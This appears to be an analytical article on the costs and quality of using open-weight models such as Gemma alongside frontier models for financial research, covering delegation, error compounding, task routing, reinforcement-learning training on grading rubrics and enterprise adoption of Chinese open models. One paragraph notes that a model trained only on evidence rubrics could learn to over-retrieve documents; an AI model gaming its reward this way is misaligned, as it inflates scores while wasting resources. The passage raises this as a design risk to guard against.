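Delegation cuts costs by a factor of 4.5, compared with 40 for full replacement, but it saves 31 of the 39 cents per question that full replacement would save. Giving Gemma the remaining work saves only another 7.8 cents. If an undetected error costs $100, this extra step saves money only if it adds fewer than one error per 1,300 questions or so. For most work where errors matter, a firm would do better to stop at delegation.

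The example leaves out the cost of coordinating the helpers and reading what they return. Even a good lead model also can't fully correct for documents the helpers miss, because it may not detect that anything is missing. If Gemma overlooks a small private company with an obesity drug, the frontier model will probably leave that company out of its table. A second search by another copy of Gemma would cost less than a cent and might find it. Ackerson and Campos report no test of this arrangement, so the size of the problem is unknown.

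### Errors over ten steps

Longer jobs make small differences in accuracy more important. Ackerson and Campos write that 95% accuracy per step falls to that of a coin toss over ten steps, but this exaggerates the effect. If the steps are independent and one error ruins the result, the chance of success is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

It takes 14 steps at 95% to fall below one half, or an accuracy of about 93% per step to reach it in ten.

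Small differences in accuracy matter more when a job has many steps. A model with 95% accuracy per step would complete 60% of ten-step jobs, compared with 54% for a model with 94% accuracy. AlphaSense's test measured the quality of single answers, so two models with similar scores could still differ noticeably on longer work.

Checking between steps helps much more than it may seem from the change in accuracy per step. If the lead model caught and fixed half of the errors at each step, that accuracy would rise from 95% to 97.5%, and 78% of the jobs would succeed. Gemma is cheap and fast enough to repeat a step and compare the results, though it may misread a table the same way each time.

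### Routing by type of task

AlphaSense's best result came from routing each type of task to the model that does it best. Judges preferred the routed system to the vector-search baseline in about 74% of comparisons (2.8 to 1), compared with 68% for the best single model with the full harness. The six-point gap is not much larger than the test's margin of error.

The test used routing to improve quality. Ackerson and Campos don't say how many questions went to Gemma or what the routed system cost. A router that always picks the best model might rarely use Gemma, which scored well below the leaders overall. To save money, AlphaSense would need a different rule, such as picking the cheapest model that scores within a fixed margin of the best. It would also need a reliable way to recognise the type of task from a messy question before any model had worked on it.

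According to a report by the software company F5, cited in International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026), organisations already use seven models on average, and 52% chain or coordinate more than one.

The hardest tasks are still a reason to keep using a frontier model. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 206 very difficult professional tasks in 11 fields, including finance. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, while the best model from any company other than OpenAI and Anthropic scored 10.9%. But Kan and colleagues write that many tasks don't justify the price of Fable 5.2.

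### Training a search model on the rubrics

In the longer term, AlphaSense plans to replace general models in the gathering step with its own search model. Ackerson and Campos want to train it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The reward would come from the rubrics used to grade the nine models.

Scale AI describes how this works. A student model produces an answer, a judge model scores it against the rubric, and an algorithm called GRPO uses the score to adjust the student. GRPO compares several attempts at the same question. If attempt *i* gets a reward of *r*, its advantage is

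$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where the bar marks the group's average and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose four attempts at the restaurant question earn 35, 28, 26 and 22 points. The average is 27.75, and the advantages are about 1.5, 0.1, −0.4 and −1.2. Training then makes the searches in the first attempt more likely and those in the last less likely. AlphaSense has not said whether it uses this algorithm.

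Using the evidence rubrics as the only reward in training would be risky. They don't penalise irrelevant documents, so a model could learn to retrieve more than it needs, as Opus 5 did. AlphaSense would have to penalise the model for the tokens it uses, or also reward the quality of the final answer. It would also need to test the trained model on new questions, since a high score on its training questions would be weak evidence of its ability.

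The stated aim is for the new model to match the routed system's quality at up to 40 times lower cost. The article gives that quality as "~2.8x", but the figure is a 2.8:1 preference ratio, which doesn't mean that the answers are 2.8 times as good. AlphaSense appears to have published no results for the new model as of early December 2026.

The data company Databricks also reports success with this idea, using two models that it sells. In September, it introduced a search model that decides how many steps each question needs. Databricks says the model matches Sonnet 5's quality in half the time (Kerner, 2026, *Databricks-trained AI agents match Claude and GPT-5.6 Luna's answer quality*). It had earlier used reinforcement learning to train KARL, an agent that it says beats frontier models on cost, speed and quality when answering questions about company data.

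The most encouraging public example is *DR Tulu 2*, in which Chen, Faria and colleagues trained a research agent on general web, finance and science questions. The agent has 4 billion parameters, compared with Gemma's 31 billion. It beat other open research agents on 9 of 10 tests and performed about as well as general models nearly 100 times its size. Replacing live web searches with a stored collection of pages during training made searching 260 times cheaper. AlphaSense already has such a collection in its library. If its training plan succeeds, the trained model could take over the gathering work that Gemma now looks suitable for.

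### Which firms use open-weight models

Use of open-weight models grew quickly in 2026, though the figures vary widely by source. Databricks found that their share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*). The data come from more than 10,000 organisations that use the company's gateway, a service that passes requests to different models (Le Monde Informatique, 2026, *IA en entreprise*). On a gateway run by Vercel, a web application host, the share rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*).

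Customers of these gateways are probably more eager than most firms to try new models. In August, Kulp (2026) found in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* that open-weight models were still far from the norm in large companies, many of which were only experimenting with them. Kulp adds that the models were more popular in highly regulated industries, which is relevant to banks.

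Open models' share of tokens also overstates their share of spending. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on business spending, draws on a September survey of 400 American decision-makers. Menlo is a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) gives the report's average prices as about $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for proprietary ones. At those prices, a 31% share of tokens would be only about 8% of spending. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google increased their combined share of spending from 50% to 69%, so firms seem to be adding open-weight models for some work while spending more on proprietary ones.

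Few firms make full use of a model's weights. In Menlo's report, only 10% of AI developers train models further, up from 6% a year earlier, and 91% of that 10% rely on outside help.

In the same report, Chinese models account for 89% of American companies' spending on open models. Kimi leads with 61%, while Meta's Llama, the most popular Western family, has 7%. Spending may be a poor measure of use, since companies can download the models for free. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers, one of which helps summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

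This dependence on Chinese models has become a political problem. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China argue that American developers offer no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance that firms want. They also note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The committees' Republican chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. A bank that expects similar rules for itself may avoid building on a model it might have to remove. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one embedded model could take six months, although it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

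Running a Chinese model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China, as the committees acknowledge. The risk of a future ban and doubts about the model's behaviour remain. Gemma avoids the risk of such a ban because it comes from an American company. Its Apache 2.0 licence also has no special terms for large users. It still needs the same testing and security as any other model.

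Firms would lose little quality on AlphaSense's questions by choosing an American model, because Kimi K3 was the only Chinese model that scored noticeably higher than Gemma. They can now also consider Inkling 2 Small, a newer American model that tied with Sonnet 5.5 on Vals AI's finance test.
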